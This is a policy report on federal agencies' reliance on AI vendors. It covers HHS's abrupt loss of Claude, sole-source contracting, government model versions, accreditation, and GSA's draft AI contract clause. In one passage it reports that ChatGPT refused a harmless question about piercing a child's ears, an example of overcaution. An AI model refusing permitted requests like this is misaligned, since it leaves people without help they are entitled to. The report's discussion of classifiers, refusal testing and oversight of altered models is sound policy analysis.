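HHS's AI leaders learned within an hour of the president's order of 27 February that the department would disable Claude, and thousands of employees had only a few hours to save their chats and coding projects, according to The Hill's *'Nobody really knows'* (2026). An unnamed HHS leader told the newspaper that "everybody's work was lost" and called the removal a waste of taxpayers' money, but also said that staff could use equivalent tools.

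The following Monday, HHS emailed staff to tell them to move their work to its other approved products. In *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*, NOTUS quoted an FDA employee who said Claude had "no substitute" for study reviews, regulatory writing or programming in R, a statistics language. The FDA had spent a year training reviewers to write prompts. The decision, if confirmed, would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts".

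This prediction came from one anonymous employee, who could still reach Claude through Elsa at the time. On 6 April, Swift (2026) reported in *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* that, after a judge blocked the president's order, agencies began telling staff they could log in again. HHS employees also recovered their earlier conversations and data, according to TechRadar's *'Orwellian Notion'*. It is less clear whether all the unfinished coding projects survived. Staff had still lost the five weeks and the time they had spent redoing work in another product.

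HHS may lose less in an ordinary change of supplier than it did in March, because much of the damage came from the speed of the shutdown. The HHS leader told The Hill that a gradual phase-out "would have been annoying". NASA, by contrast, planned to work within the six months that the president's order allowed some users. With that much time, HHS staff could have exported their chats and tried their prompts on ChatGPT before losing Claude.

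But the five weeks may not show all the work needed to replace Claude. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reports that HHS soon described the shutdown as temporary and told its divisions' technology chiefs to look for dependencies and alternatives without "implementing changes now". Its offices could therefore put off rebuilding whatever depended on Claude.

Other departments seem to have had less trouble. A Treasury spokesman told FedScoop that about 100 engineers who had used Anthropic's products for coding had moved "easily" to alternatives from OpenAI and Google. He had a reason to say so, since the Treasury secretary himself had announced the removal, but the claim is plausible. Programmers keep their code in ordinary files that any coding assistant can read, while an FDA reviewer may have months of instructions and discussion stored inside Claude.

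### Elsa's move to Gemini

The FDA could replace Claude without replacing Elsa. By March, staff could already choose Gemini inside the assistant, and the FDA announced on an internal banner that Gemini would become the "primary model going forward". The FDA encouraged staff to start exploring Gemini while both models were available.

Employees can keep using an assistant like Elsa while their agency changes the model behind it, so the agency avoids much of the technical work of switching. The State Department had also built its internal chatbot on several models, and a person who knew the system told FedScoop that the ban had vindicated this choice.

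Such a design does less to reduce reliance that comes from reviewers' habits. If a reviewer has refined an instruction so that Claude lists every patient who dropped out of a drug trial, the same instruction might produce a less complete list from Gemini. She would also have to learn what kinds of mistakes Gemini makes, so that she knows which parts of a summary to check against the original study.

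This is behavioural lock-in, and the FDA employee's reaction to Gemini suggests how strong it can be. The employee told NOTUS that Gemini was a good social chatbot, but "I am not looking for an AI to flirt with." The employee wanted close analysis of complex scientific reports. However, Claude may simply have been better at this work, even for someone who had never used either product.

After its leaders decided to change models, the FDA began moving from Claude to Gemini, even though some staff were attached to Claude. FedScoop's October account mentions the transition but no return to Claude after the court's ruling. Fierce Biotech suggested that losing Claude could hinder the FDA's efforts to speed up reviews, but HHS hadn't answered its questions about this. A fair test of whether reviews became slower or worse would need review times and error rates from before and after the change.

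### The October notice

On 19 October HHS posted a notice on SAM.gov, the federal website for contract opportunities, saying it intended to give Anthropic a "limited continuity of services award". *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (Alder, 2026) quotes the notice. HHS wanted chat, drafting, summaries, data-analysis workflows, access to applications and administrative controls. It presented the award as an interim measure until it could hold a competition for AI services across the department.

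HHS argued that only Claude could meet this need, because Claude is Anthropic's own family of models and "the requirement is continuity of the existing Claude deployment". That reasoning is circular. ChatGPT and Gemini can also chat, draft and summarise, and they fail to qualify only because HHS defined its need as continuing to use Claude. An agency could justify renewing almost any product this way.

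Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who had warned about the one-dollar deals, told Alder that the notice looked like an admission of dependence. If HHS found switching too painful or expensive, she said, it had negotiated poorly despite the warnings. She also doubted that such general services could justify a sole-source award. The reasoning sounded to her like "this is going to be a pain, so let's just keep it going", which is "not a normal justification". Federal law allows awards without competition when only one supplier can meet a need, but a lack of advance planning doesn't justify them. Neither HHS nor Anthropic responded to Alder's questions.

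Tillipman's criticism of the justification is convincing. The notice is weaker evidence of dependence, because an official who wants to avoid a competition has to argue that no other supplier will do. An office that only wanted to avoid a disruption in November would write the same thing as one that couldn't function without Claude. The size of the award also matters. Alder gives neither its value nor its length, and says it is hard to tell which of the department's agreements the award would continue. A few months of Claude for the department's heaviest users would be a small matter, but a year for the whole department would be a large purchase without competition.

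HHS often uses short sole-source contracts, known as bridges, to cover the gap before a competition. The FDA planned one for Acumen, a company that coordinates safety monitoring of biological medicines, because changing suppliers would "introduce delays and inefficiencies". In January the FDA (2026) proposed another for Sentinel, its system for monitoring the safety of medical products. HHS also planned a six-month bridge for cloud services at an office of the National Institutes of Health. So the Anthropic notice looks fairly routine for HHS.

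The Acumen case differs in one important way, because the bridge there extended work that Acumen had originally won in a competition. HHS had taken up Anthropic's one-dollar offer, which GSA had negotiated without making Anthropic compete against OpenAI or Google. HHS still promises a competition, but Anthropic will enter it as the current supplier, an advantage that Ask Sage had warned about in its protests.

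The notice could also have weakened HHS's bargaining position on price, because HHS said publicly that no rival could do the job. Eight days later, GSA announced Anthropic's 40 percent discount for all agencies. The discount probably limited this effect, because HHS would have little reason to accept worse terms than any other agency could get.

### Why HHS might have kept Claude

HHS had already done much of the usual work of switching from Claude. It had approved ChatGPT and Gemini and made them available to staff, who had then spent five weeks without Claude. Switching would still have meant losing saved conversations and adapting prompts that work best with Claude, along with any software that HHS had connected to it. The software could matter most. The "data-analysis workflows" in the notice might be programs that would take months to rebuild and test, or they might just be employees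 uploading spreadsheets.

HHS may also have kept Claude because people there thought it was better, as the FDA employee clearly did. On the day of the notice, HHS was preparing to pay for Claude even though agencies could still get Gemini for 47 cents, as Wilkinson reported. It would have had little reason to do that if it only wanted a cheap chatbot.

However, the passages of the notice that Alder quotes list functions that Claude's rivals also offer, and contain no claim that Claude performed better. If HHS had found that Claude made fewer mistakes in study reviews, it could have made a much stronger argument. The HHS leader's remark about equivalent tools also suggests that not everyone in the department shared the FDA employee's opinion.

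HHS was still planning to find out which products suited its staff. In June it asked companies for advice on a trial of advanced AI models and gave them two days to reply. According to HHS's *Request for Information*, the trial would start with up to 1,000 users and run for six months, with options to extend. Washington Technology's *HHS to pit AI vendors against each other in parallel pilots* (2026) reports that HHS then invited proposals and said it would run trials with several suppliers in parallel. It wanted to see how staff used the products and which workflows they affected before committing to a larger contract.

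The plan also called for a common unit of AI consumption, which could be useful because developers count and price tokens differently. If Claude uses twice as many tokens as Gemini to summarise the same report, it could still cost more even with a lower price per token.

The plan could favour suppliers because HHS wanted each contractor to give recommendations for the larger purchase that would follow. A company could therefore advise on a competition it hoped to win. Running several trials at once would reduce this problem, since OpenAI and Anthropic would presumably give different advice.

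The timetable helps explain why HHS ended up without a competition. Proposals were due on 2 July, so even a trial that began the next day would have lasted until January 2027. GSA had listed the one-dollar offer as ending in August, so HHS could see in June that cheap access would probably end months before the trials did. It could have held a smaller competition to cover the gap.

HHS has a partial excuse. The offer's end date kept changing, and when HHS posted its notice, it may not have known what Claude would cost through GSA in November. But HHS would still have needed a justification with the new discount, because agencies must follow the usual competition rules when they order through GSA.

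Administrative convenience is thus a good explanation for the lack of competition, but a poorer one for keeping Claude at all. Letting Claude lapse and sending everyone to the alternatives, as HHS had done in March, would have required the least paperwork. Staff had been "really upset" then, according to The Hill's source, and officials presumably did not want to repeat the experience.

Most likely, HHS ran out of time to hold a competition, and enough people valued Claude that officials preferred a questionable notice to another shutdown. That would be a fairly mild, mostly behavioural form of lock-in. It would fall short of commercial dependence, because HHS had kept going without Claude in the spring and had other products available. This judgement would have to change if important software turns out to rely on Claude.

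### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The department's usage records from the spring could help show whether staff used Claude out of habit or because they preferred it. People who had relied on Claude had to work with ChatGPT or Gemini for five weeks, so by April they had already done much of the work of switching. If they went back to Claude for new work, they probably thought it was better. If they returned only to look up old conversations, their stored work was the draw. If many never returned, HHS had less reason to insist on continuity.

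The planned trials could test quality more directly. HHS could give the same study report to two groups of reviewers, one that had used Claude for a year and one that had used none of the products. It could hide the model's name and have independent experts score the results. If both groups did better with Claude, this would support the FDA employee's view. If only the experienced Claude users did, their training would be the more likely reason. HHS would then have to decide whether a better price or product justified retraining them.

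The lists of dependencies that HHS asked its divisions to start making in March would be the most useful documents for judging how technically difficult it would be to leave Anthropic. If they contained only a few automated reports, HHS could leave fairly easily. If they included systems that process applications or payments, the continuity argument would be much stronger than the description in the notice suggests.

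How temporary the award is depends on the competition HHS has promised. HHS plans a blanket purchase agreement with several suppliers, under which its offices could order AI services as needed, but in October Alder couldn't tell whether the competition had begun. If HHS opens it soon and Anthropic has to compete for orders, the award will have been a short bridge, as HHS said. A second extension would be harder to justify, because HHS could no longer attribute it to the end of the one-dollar offer.

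## Government versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok

When HHS lost Claude in March, its staff could use ChatGPT and Gemini instead. An agency that handles tax records or military plans may have fewer alternatives, because it can only use products that meet its security requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI sell special versions of their products to such agencies.

A government version usually runs the same model as the commercial product, but under stricter security. Some features arrive later or not at all. The developer occasionally also changes the model or the rules on how customers may use it.

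### Security levels, features and altered models

FedRAMP sorts cloud services into Low, Moderate and High, according to how much harm a breach could do. The Pentagon has its own scale, on which Impact Level 5 (IL5) covers sensitive unclassified information and Level 6 covers secret information. Both scales apply to the cloud service that hosts a model, because a model is only a software component, as Anthropic's *Claude for government* explains. A High authorisation means an agency's files should be well protected, but it doesn't measure how often Claude gets an answer wrong.

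| Product | Where it runs | Security level | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Gov | The agency's own Microsoft Azure cloud | Depends on the agency's setup | GPT-4o at launch, as in the commercial product |
| ChatGPT Enterprise for FedRAMP | A service that OpenAI manages | FedRAMP Moderate | OpenAI's latest commercial models |
| ChatGPT Mil | GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform | IL5 | ChatGPT, customised for the military |
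| Claude for Government | Palantir's secure platform | FedRAMP High | Commercial Claude models |
| Claude Gov | Amazon's classified cloud | Classified | Claude models altered for national security work |
| Gemini for Government | Google's commercial cloud | FedRAMP High and IL5 | Gemini models |
| Grok for Government | GenAI.mil, for the military | IL5 | Grok models |

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov in January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025), agencies host the product themselves so that they can manage their own security. OpenAI runs the newer FedRAMP version, which lacks some features of the commercial version. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* states that the FedRAMP web version offers only chat, and that its web search relies on stored copies of pages that may be out of date.

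Claude for Government has no website or mobile app, so staff have to use a desktop program. Anthropic added its coding tool and its agent for office work to the product as a public test version in July 2026 (Anthropic, *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government*, 2026). The product became generally available on 30 September, with what Anthropic calls "near-feature parity" with its commercial products.

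The clearest case of an altered model is Claude Gov, which Anthropic announced in June 2025 for agencies that work with classified information. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), the models "refuse less" when handling such material, interpret defence documents better and work in more of the languages that matter to intelligence agencies. xAI (2025) also offered custom models for national security, and promised engineers with security clearances to help install its products.

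OpenAI changed its usage rules for the military. ChatGPT Gov falls under the company's ordinary usage policies, but OpenAI says in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that the safeguards on the military version support "all lawful uses", the wording that Anthropic refused.

### The Pentagon's awards and GenAI.mil

In July 2025, three weeks before the first one-dollar offer, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards of up to $200 million each to develop AI agents for a range of military and office tasks (CDAO, 2025). Parts of the military were already using AI models, according to the same announcement, through an Army service powered by Ask Sage, the small company that would soon protest against the one-dollar deals.

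The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 for its 3 million military and civilian staff. Google Cloud supplied the first product, Gemini for Government (Google Cloud, 2025). Officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow, but the dispute over military uses kept Claude off the platform. ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), which names Grok's supplier as Starshield AI. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, uses the Starshield name for its government business.

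GenAI.mil had a million users by February, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. It had 1.7 million by the start of September (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Later that month, a senior official said that more than 2 million people had used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That is about two-thirds of the department's workforce.

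These numbers partly reflect an instruction from Hegseth, whose launch message told all staff to log in and make AI part of their work "every single day" (quoted in Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). The half a million "power users" reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) are a better sign of reliance, though a lot depends on how the Pentagon defines them.

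A Pentagon official told Vincent that the department was building a system that "prevents AI vendor lock". Offering Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok side by side should help, but Gemini was the only one on the platform for nearly nine months, and many staff will have learned to use AI on it. The Pentagon could check how many of them have tried ChatGPT or Grok since August, and how many kept using them. This would be an unusually good test of whether habit keeps staff on Gemini, because they can switch without paying or waiting for a security review.

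### Accreditation as a barrier to switching

Security authorisation can take a long time even for a large company. In January 2025 OpenAI said it was working towards FedRAMP's Moderate and High levels for ChatGPT Enterprise, and it announced the Moderate authorisation 15 months later, in April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The military version launched almost seven months after it was announced. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that it had gone through months of security testing.

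OpenAI also had help from FedRAMP, which in August 2025 created a faster route for AI chat services and put ChatGPT Enterprise first on the list. To qualify, a service needs either demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers (FedRAMP, 2025). It must also be on GSA's schedule. These are reasonable ways to decide which reviews to do first, but they favour suppliers that agencies already want. A one-dollar price is a good way to create that demand, and a small company can't easily match it.

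An agency whose data requires a High authorisation has fewer alternatives than HHS's chatbot users had. If it leaves Claude for Government, it can move to Gemini. OpenAI's managed service has only a Moderate authorisation, so to use ChatGPT the agency would have to host it in a suitable cloud of its own and get its security officials to approve the setup.

Fewer alternatives can mean higher prices. In the earlier invented example, a rival charged $191 per user and switching cost the agency $50 per user per year, so the current supplier could charge up to $241. If that rival lacks the necessary authorisation and the cheapest authorised one charges $240, the current supplier can charge up to $290, even though switching still costs $50.

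OpenAI can't convert an existing ChatGPT Enterprise workspace into a FedRAMP one, so an agency that starts with the ordinary version and later needs the more secure one has to set up and configure a new workspace. But OpenAI offers to move the agency's users and their conversations, which makes upgrading with OpenAI easier than switching to Google.

Once a supplier is authorised, other agencies can approve it more easily because they can reuse the security evidence. Each agency must still give its own approval, and FedRAMP's marketplace entry for OpenAI's service shows only one, though that count may be out of date.

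Agencies can also get Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds, in which case they rely on the cloud company, rather than Anthropic, to host it. Amazon authorises each new model separately for its government cloud, so an agency may have to wait for the latest one. Claude for Government operates under Palantir's FedRAMP authorisation, so an agency that uses it needs both Anthropic and Palantir.

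### Control over updates and safety systems

An agency that uses a developer's hosted service doesn't fully control which model it gets. OpenAI's FedRAMP service for software developers provides the latest family of models but no older ones. If a benefits office has tested its instructions on one model, it will have to test them again when OpenAI withdraws that model. This weakens lock-in a little, because the office can run the same tests on Gemini at the same time.

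The developer may also control what the model will do. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about written restrictions, but Jessica Tillipman argues in *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology, 2026) that a supplier may have more power through how it builds and runs the system.

Her example is OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon for classified work, reached hours after Anthropic's talks failed. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". But the models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the protections around the model. These include classifiers, programs that check how people use the model and can block requests. OpenAI can update them at any time, and its own cleared staff help run the system.

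Suppose a classifier blocks a military analyst's lawful request, even though the contract permits it. The Pentagon could argue that OpenAI must change the classifier, and OpenAI could reply that it has full discretion. Tillipman notes that the published parts of the agreement don't settle who would be right.

A written restriction is weaker in practice because it doesn't block a forbidden use as it happens. If the Pentagon broke one, the supplier would have to find out before it could start a dispute or end the contract, and Tillipman points out that by then the forbidden use would already have happened. The Pentagon thus rejected Anthropic's two written limits but accepted an arrangement that could, at least in theory, constrain it more.

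But OpenAI may have less power than this suggests. In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military work, and those constraints could easily include classifiers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that they would not get to make operational decisions. He hoped the government would tolerate the safety stack because OpenAI's models were good, but he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the military whatever it wanted. A supplier can insist on its safety systems only while the customer has no acceptable replacement, which is more likely when few companies have the necessary authorisation.

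OpenAI's arrangement may not have been new, either. OpenAI says other developers relied mainly on usage policies in their national security work. But *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a blog post by the commentator thezvi, says Claude Gov also had classifiers that could refuse requests, and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. The claim about monitoring is hard to reconcile with Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude. The arrangements may have differed between installations, but the court record is the stronger evidence.

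Civilian agencies could have the same problem on a smaller scale. An FDA reviewer might ask a model how a toxin in a new drug damages cells, and a classifier meant to stop people from making biological weapons might block the question. The reviewer could ask the developer for an exception or try another model. If the agency has approved only one product, the developer in effect decides whether she can use AI for that part of her job.

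### What agencies gain

Without these versions, agencies could use AI only for their less sensitive work. Anthropic says that agencies that handle criminal justice records or federal tax information typically use Claude for Government or a secure cloud version, because its ordinary business product has no FedRAMP authorisation. Intelligence analysts need a model that runs on a classified network and will discuss the material stored there.

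Some of this work may be very important. Anthropic reports that a federal security team used its Mythos model to find and fix, in about two days, a flaw that could have let an attacker take over a critical system. A human test a month earlier had missed the flaw. Anthropic chose this example and doesn't name the agency, so it doesn't show what results are typical. Still, it would be hard to justify keeping such a tool from government systems just to avoid dependence.

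Officials who use current models also learn what the models can do. Los Alamos National Laboratory, for example, has studied how scientists could use GPT-4o safely in biological research. An FTC lawyer who investigates AI agents would probably ask better questions if she had used one.

But the versions that officials get can give them an outdated impression of what AI can do. If the FTC lawyer used the web version of ChatGPT for FedRAMP, she would have a chatbot but no agent. The one-dollar Claude offer covered only Haiku and Sonnet, Anthropic's smaller models, according to Carahsoft's *GSA OneGov Initiative*. An official who had used nothing else could easily have underestimated the company's best models. Test access is more useful than an office licence to overseers who need to judge the most capable models.

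### Can outsiders test the altered models?

Outside researchers can learn a fair amount about Claude for Government by testing commercial Claude, because the two products use the same models. They can't do this with Claude Gov, which Anthropic offers only to people who work in classified environments. Anthropic says the Claude Gov models went through the same "rigorous safety testing" as its others, but it gave no results in its announcement.

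The results would be useful because a model that refuses less when it reads classified documents may also have become more willing to help with something dangerous, such as making a biological weapon. Anthropic may well have avoided this, but outsiders can't tell from the announcement. They also can't check OpenAI's assurance that it doesn't give the Pentagon "guardrails off" models.

Anthropic publishes a guide to configuring Claude for Government securely, and customers who sign a confidentiality agreement can read a summary of an outside attempt to break into the desktop program. These documents can help an agency protect its data, but they don't cover how an altered model behaves.

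The federal testing centre has relevant experience with models whose safeguards developers have reduced. But its evaluations are unclassified, so Claude Gov may fall outside its usual work. The NSA has the necessary clearances, but it reportedly uses Mythos, so it might be testing a supplier whose products its staff want to keep.

Evaluators with security clearances could test Claude Gov by giving it and commercial Claude the same two sets of requests. One set would ask for ordinary analysis of documents with classified markings, and the other for help with clearly dangerous tasks. If Claude Gov refused fewer requests than commercial Claude only in the first set, Anthropic would have made the narrow change it described. The evaluators could publish the refusal rates without revealing secrets.

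## The GSA's draft AI contract clause and its shared platform USAi

A developer can learn something about an agency from how much it uses a model, even if nobody at the company reads what the agency's staff type. GSA has tried to limit this with a standard contract clause, which it issued as policy in autumn 2026 after several drafts. GSA also hopes the clause will make it easier for agencies to leave a supplier. It had already built USAi, a platform where agencies can use several developers' models side by side.

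### What a developer may keep, read or train on

Content means the prompts that staff type, the files they upload and the answers they get. Metadata is the record of that activity, such as who logged in, when, and how many tokens they used. Aggregate statistics combine many such records into figures such as an agency's monthly total or a model's average response time.

Many large suppliers already commit not to train on customers' inputs and outputs, as Tillipman notes in *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (2026), but those commitments don't cover logs and other records of use. Standard licences also let suppliers use ratings and automatic error reports to improve their products, according to *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) by the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell to the government.

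GSA proposed much stricter terms in March 2026, in GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026):

| Data | Example | Usual commercial terms | GSA's March draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | A prompt and the letter it produced | Many developers promise not to train on it | Government owns it; no training; company staff may read it only when strictly necessary; deletion when the contract ends |
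| Feedback | A thumbs-down on an answer | Supplier may use it to improve the product | Government owns it; no use for improvement if it includes government data and confidential information |
| Metadata | Login times; who uploaded a file | Promises about training often don't cover it | Government owns it if it shows how an agency uses the model |
| Aggregate statistics | Average response time | Supplier keeps them to run the service | Supplier may keep them if they show nothing about government use |

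The draft also barred suppliers from using government data to inform their "sales, monetization, strategy" or other business decisions. Three months earlier, the federal chief information officer had welcomed the idea of suppliers studying each agency's use and basing renewal prices on it.

The draft didn't define "government usage context", the phrase that separated protected records from ordinary technical ones. Tillipman uses the term "data dust" for the traces that show what an agency is working on and what it might want next. A supplier that collects enough data dust could use it to set prices or write its next bid, and the agency might never find out.

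### An overseer that uses the model of a company it investigates

Suppose that 15 FTC lawyers use ChatGPT to help them investigate OpenAI. OpenAI doesn't train on their prompts and none of its staff read them, but it counts the tokens each account uses because it bills for them. There is no public evidence that the FTC uses ChatGPT this way or that any developer has studied an overseer's records.

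The 15 lawyers together normally use about 300,000 tokens a day. One Monday, OpenAI delivers 30,000 pages of documents to the FTC, or about 15 million tokens at roughly 500 tokens a page. On Tuesday the lawyers' 15 accounts send ChatGPT about that many tokens and get very few back.

OpenAI could reasonably infer that the lawyers had put the whole delivery through ChatGPT, and could estimate how many people were on the case. If the accounts sent another million tokens a week later and then began producing a lot of text, OpenAI might guess that the lawyers had picked out about 2,000 pages and were drafting something. That guess is weaker, because starting work on a different case would produce the same pattern.

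OpenAI could not tell from the token counts which pages interested the lawyers or what they planned to ask. But the counts might suggest when the questions are likely to arrive and how thoroughly the FTC has read the documents, which would be of some use to a company preparing its defence. File names would reveal more, because a name like "questions on the June incident" shows the subject even if nobody opens the file.

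The clause GSA issued in the autumn probably covers such records. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says the clause defines government usage context as records that reveal how the government works or support "a material inference" about its nonpublic activities, workloads, priorities or methods. Records can meet this definition together even if none does alone. Records showing a jump from 300,000 tokens to 15 million would seem to qualify.

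OpenAI would still need the token counts to send a bill, so the protection would come from limits on how it uses them. Those limits are hard to enforce, because an agency can't easily check whether someone in a company's legal department has looked at a usage chart. The lawyers could protect themselves better by using another company's model for this case. If the FTC ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, on its own computers, the model's developer would have no records of that use.

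### The federal guidance on buying AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending, addressed some of these problems in its April 2025 memorandum M-25-22. The memorandum requires agencies to protect themselves against lock-in by including contract terms on matters such as data and model portability, knowledge transfer from the supplier, and clear pricing. Suppliers may not train commercially available AI models on an agency's nonpublic data unless the agency explicitly consents. The memorandum also favours American AI products.

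This is good advice, but each agency has to turn it into contract terms and get a supplier to accept them, which is a lot of work for a one-dollar purchase. The memorandum also applied only to purchases that began around October 2025 or later, after GSA had announced the first one-dollar deals.

GSA says its OneGov agreements support M-25-22. The agreements make buying faster, one of the memorandum's aims, but most of the 2025 deals lacked the clear pricing it calls for. A standard clause could save agencies some negotiating, since every agency that bought through GSA would get the same protections. The law firm Bradley (2026) expects similar terms to spread beyond GSA because M-25-22 directs all agencies to adopt them.

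### Ownership and portability

Under the March draft, the government would own its data and any "custom developments", meaning configurations, workflows and altered models that a supplier makes specifically for the government. Any rights the supplier acquired in improvements or feedback derived from government data would pass to the government automatically. The supplier would keep its underlying model.

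The contractors' coalition objected that a company could lose its property this way. If Claude used a contractor's private reference library to write a report, the government would own the report, including any material taken from the library. GSA accepted much of this argument. Under the final clause, the government does not own a contractor's underlying material. The clause also protects material that the contractor develops independently after the contract begins, as the coalition had asked.

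Tillipman thinks ownership is the wrong tool for usage data because a supplier's knowledge of an agency's habits isn't an object it can hand over. She prefers limits on use and rights to audit and to leave. But she concedes that ownership has one advantage, which is that the supplier has to get permission instead of the government having to prove misuse.

The March draft would have required suppliers to let agencies export everything they had stored, including conversations, files and knowledge bases, in open formats such as JSON. The export would have had to keep enough structure for another system to rebuild the data. Such an export would have helped HHS in February, when thousands of employees had a few hours to save their chats by hand.

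GSA also wanted to ban proprietary technology that creates "vendor dependencies". Tillipman says the government should insist on exit rights "full stop", but thought this ban went too far because it would control how companies build their products. In the June draft, GSA instead proposed banning formats, restrictions and extra costs that "materially impair" an agency's ability to move its data.

The coalition still wanted suppliers to be able to charge for unusual exports and to satisfy the rule with their ordinary export tools. The request about tools seems reasonable, since a benefits office that only wants its old chats can use the same download button as a bank. The request about charges is riskier, because a supplier that sets its own price for an export can make leaving expensive, as cloud companies have done with egress fees. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*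 (Will, 2026) describes the October changes in detail and mentions no change to the portability terms.

Portability also matters when an agency keeps its supplier but the supplier retires a model. The March draft asked suppliers to make reasonable efforts to keep the old model running alongside its successor for 30 days after a major change, or 15 after a minor one. An FDA office could use the 30 days to run its saved prompts on both models and compare the answers. That is enough time to test a few dozen prompts, but probably not to test software that makes decisions about people's benefits.

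### "Any lawful Government purpose"

The most disputed part of the March draft gave the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but didn't require the supplier to retrain the model. GSA published this text on 6 March, a week after the president ordered agencies to stop using Claude. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that GSA had circulated an earlier draft in January, so the clause didn't begin as a response to that order. It would still have extended the Pentagon's demand to civilian agencies.

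Tillipman points out that companies often make a model refuse because they don't trust its answer. ChatGPT once declined to tell her whether needles or a device were better for piercing a child's ears, probably because its safety system reacted to the idea of using needles on a child. A supplier that kept such safeguards for a health agency might break the clause's ban on refusals, but if it removed them, the model might give a confident wrong answer and break the separate requirement to be truthful. The draft didn't settle who would bear the loss if an official relied on the wrong answer.

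GSA dropped this licence in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the revised draft limited the government's use of a product to the purposes and scope of work in each contract, and to the product's commercially available features. A developer could therefore sell an agency a model with its usual restrictions. An agency that wanted fewer restrictions would have to negotiate for that openly, which is better than settling the question in the standard terms of every federal AI contract.

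### The government's right to test

GSA also claimed the right to use its own benchmarks to run automated tests on a supplier's product at any time. The tests could cover truthfulness, bias, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". The supplier had to provide the technical means to run them, and the government could keep its methods secret.

This is a stronger right than the federal testing centre has, because GSA could make a developer's consent a condition of sale. The October clause keeps the right to test and lets the government suspend a product "at any time". It also requires suppliers to report, within seven days, any material change that significantly weakens a model's safety guardrails or makes its answers worse. An agency would then be less likely to rely on a model for months without knowing that it had changed.

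The right to test covers only what agencies buy, so it doesn't replace access to models before release. Its value also depends on who runs the tests. Most contracting officers couldn't design a test for dangerous biology knowledge, though the testing centre can help GSA.

Keeping benchmarks secret prevents companies from tuning their models to the questions, but a supplier that fails may not know what to fix. Without publishing every question, Tillipman suggests, the government could tell suppliers the criteria and give them a chance to correct the problem. GSA moved partway toward this in June, when it promised to tell suppliers why it had found them in breach of the "unbiased AI" rules.

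### American models and "unbiased AI"

The March draft allowed only "American AI Systems" and prohibited any component that a foreign entity had made, developed or controlled. This went considerably further than M-25-22, which expresses a preference for American products. AI products contain open-source software from all over the world, and it wasn't clear whether a model counted as American if its developer had processed the training data abroad.

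In June GSA replaced the ban with a duty to maximise the use of models from companies incorporated in the US and free of foreign control. Under the October clause, prime contractors don't have to pass the foreign-control rules down to the publishers of "fully open" models. Developers of these models publish the code and training data as well as the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The exemption doesn't cover models published with their weights alone, even though these can also free an agency from dependence on a single supplier.

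The "unbiased AI" rules came from a 2025 executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". GSA's March draft called for neutral models that did not favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". The June draft removed the reference to diversity but was stricter on suppliers, who had to "ensure" compliance rather than only make commercial efforts to comply.

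The GSA removed most of this language in October. Suppliers must now make "reasonable efforts" to have a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity and admit uncertainty. They must still provide, on request, documents about their testing for "unbiased AI principles", although the clause no longer lists the principles.

Tillipman's reaction was "Hallelujah", as Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’*. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the shorter version would do much less harm but still leave officials some room to "force the hand of a vendor". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that nobody could say exactly what "ideological content" meant.

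They are concerned about the government's power over developers. An administration that disliked a company's politics could use an ordinary contract to test its model for ideological content, announce that it had failed and suspend it. Anthropic could challenge the president's order in court by citing what officials had said about the company, but a supplier that failed a secret benchmark would have less evidence to cite.

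### Who answers for the model

GSA's contract is often with a reseller or a software company, which may have little control over the developer. The March draft made this contractor responsible for every company further up the supply chain. Tillipman calls this a "David and Goliath problem" and gives the example of a company that sells a document tool built on Claude. The company would have to make sure that Anthropic followed the clause. If it wrongly certified compliance, it could face a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages.

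The same problem would affect the OneGov deals, since a reseller such as Carahsoft would be responsible for OpenAI's conduct. Carahsoft is large, but it can't inspect ChatGPT's logs or stop OpenAI from changing the model.

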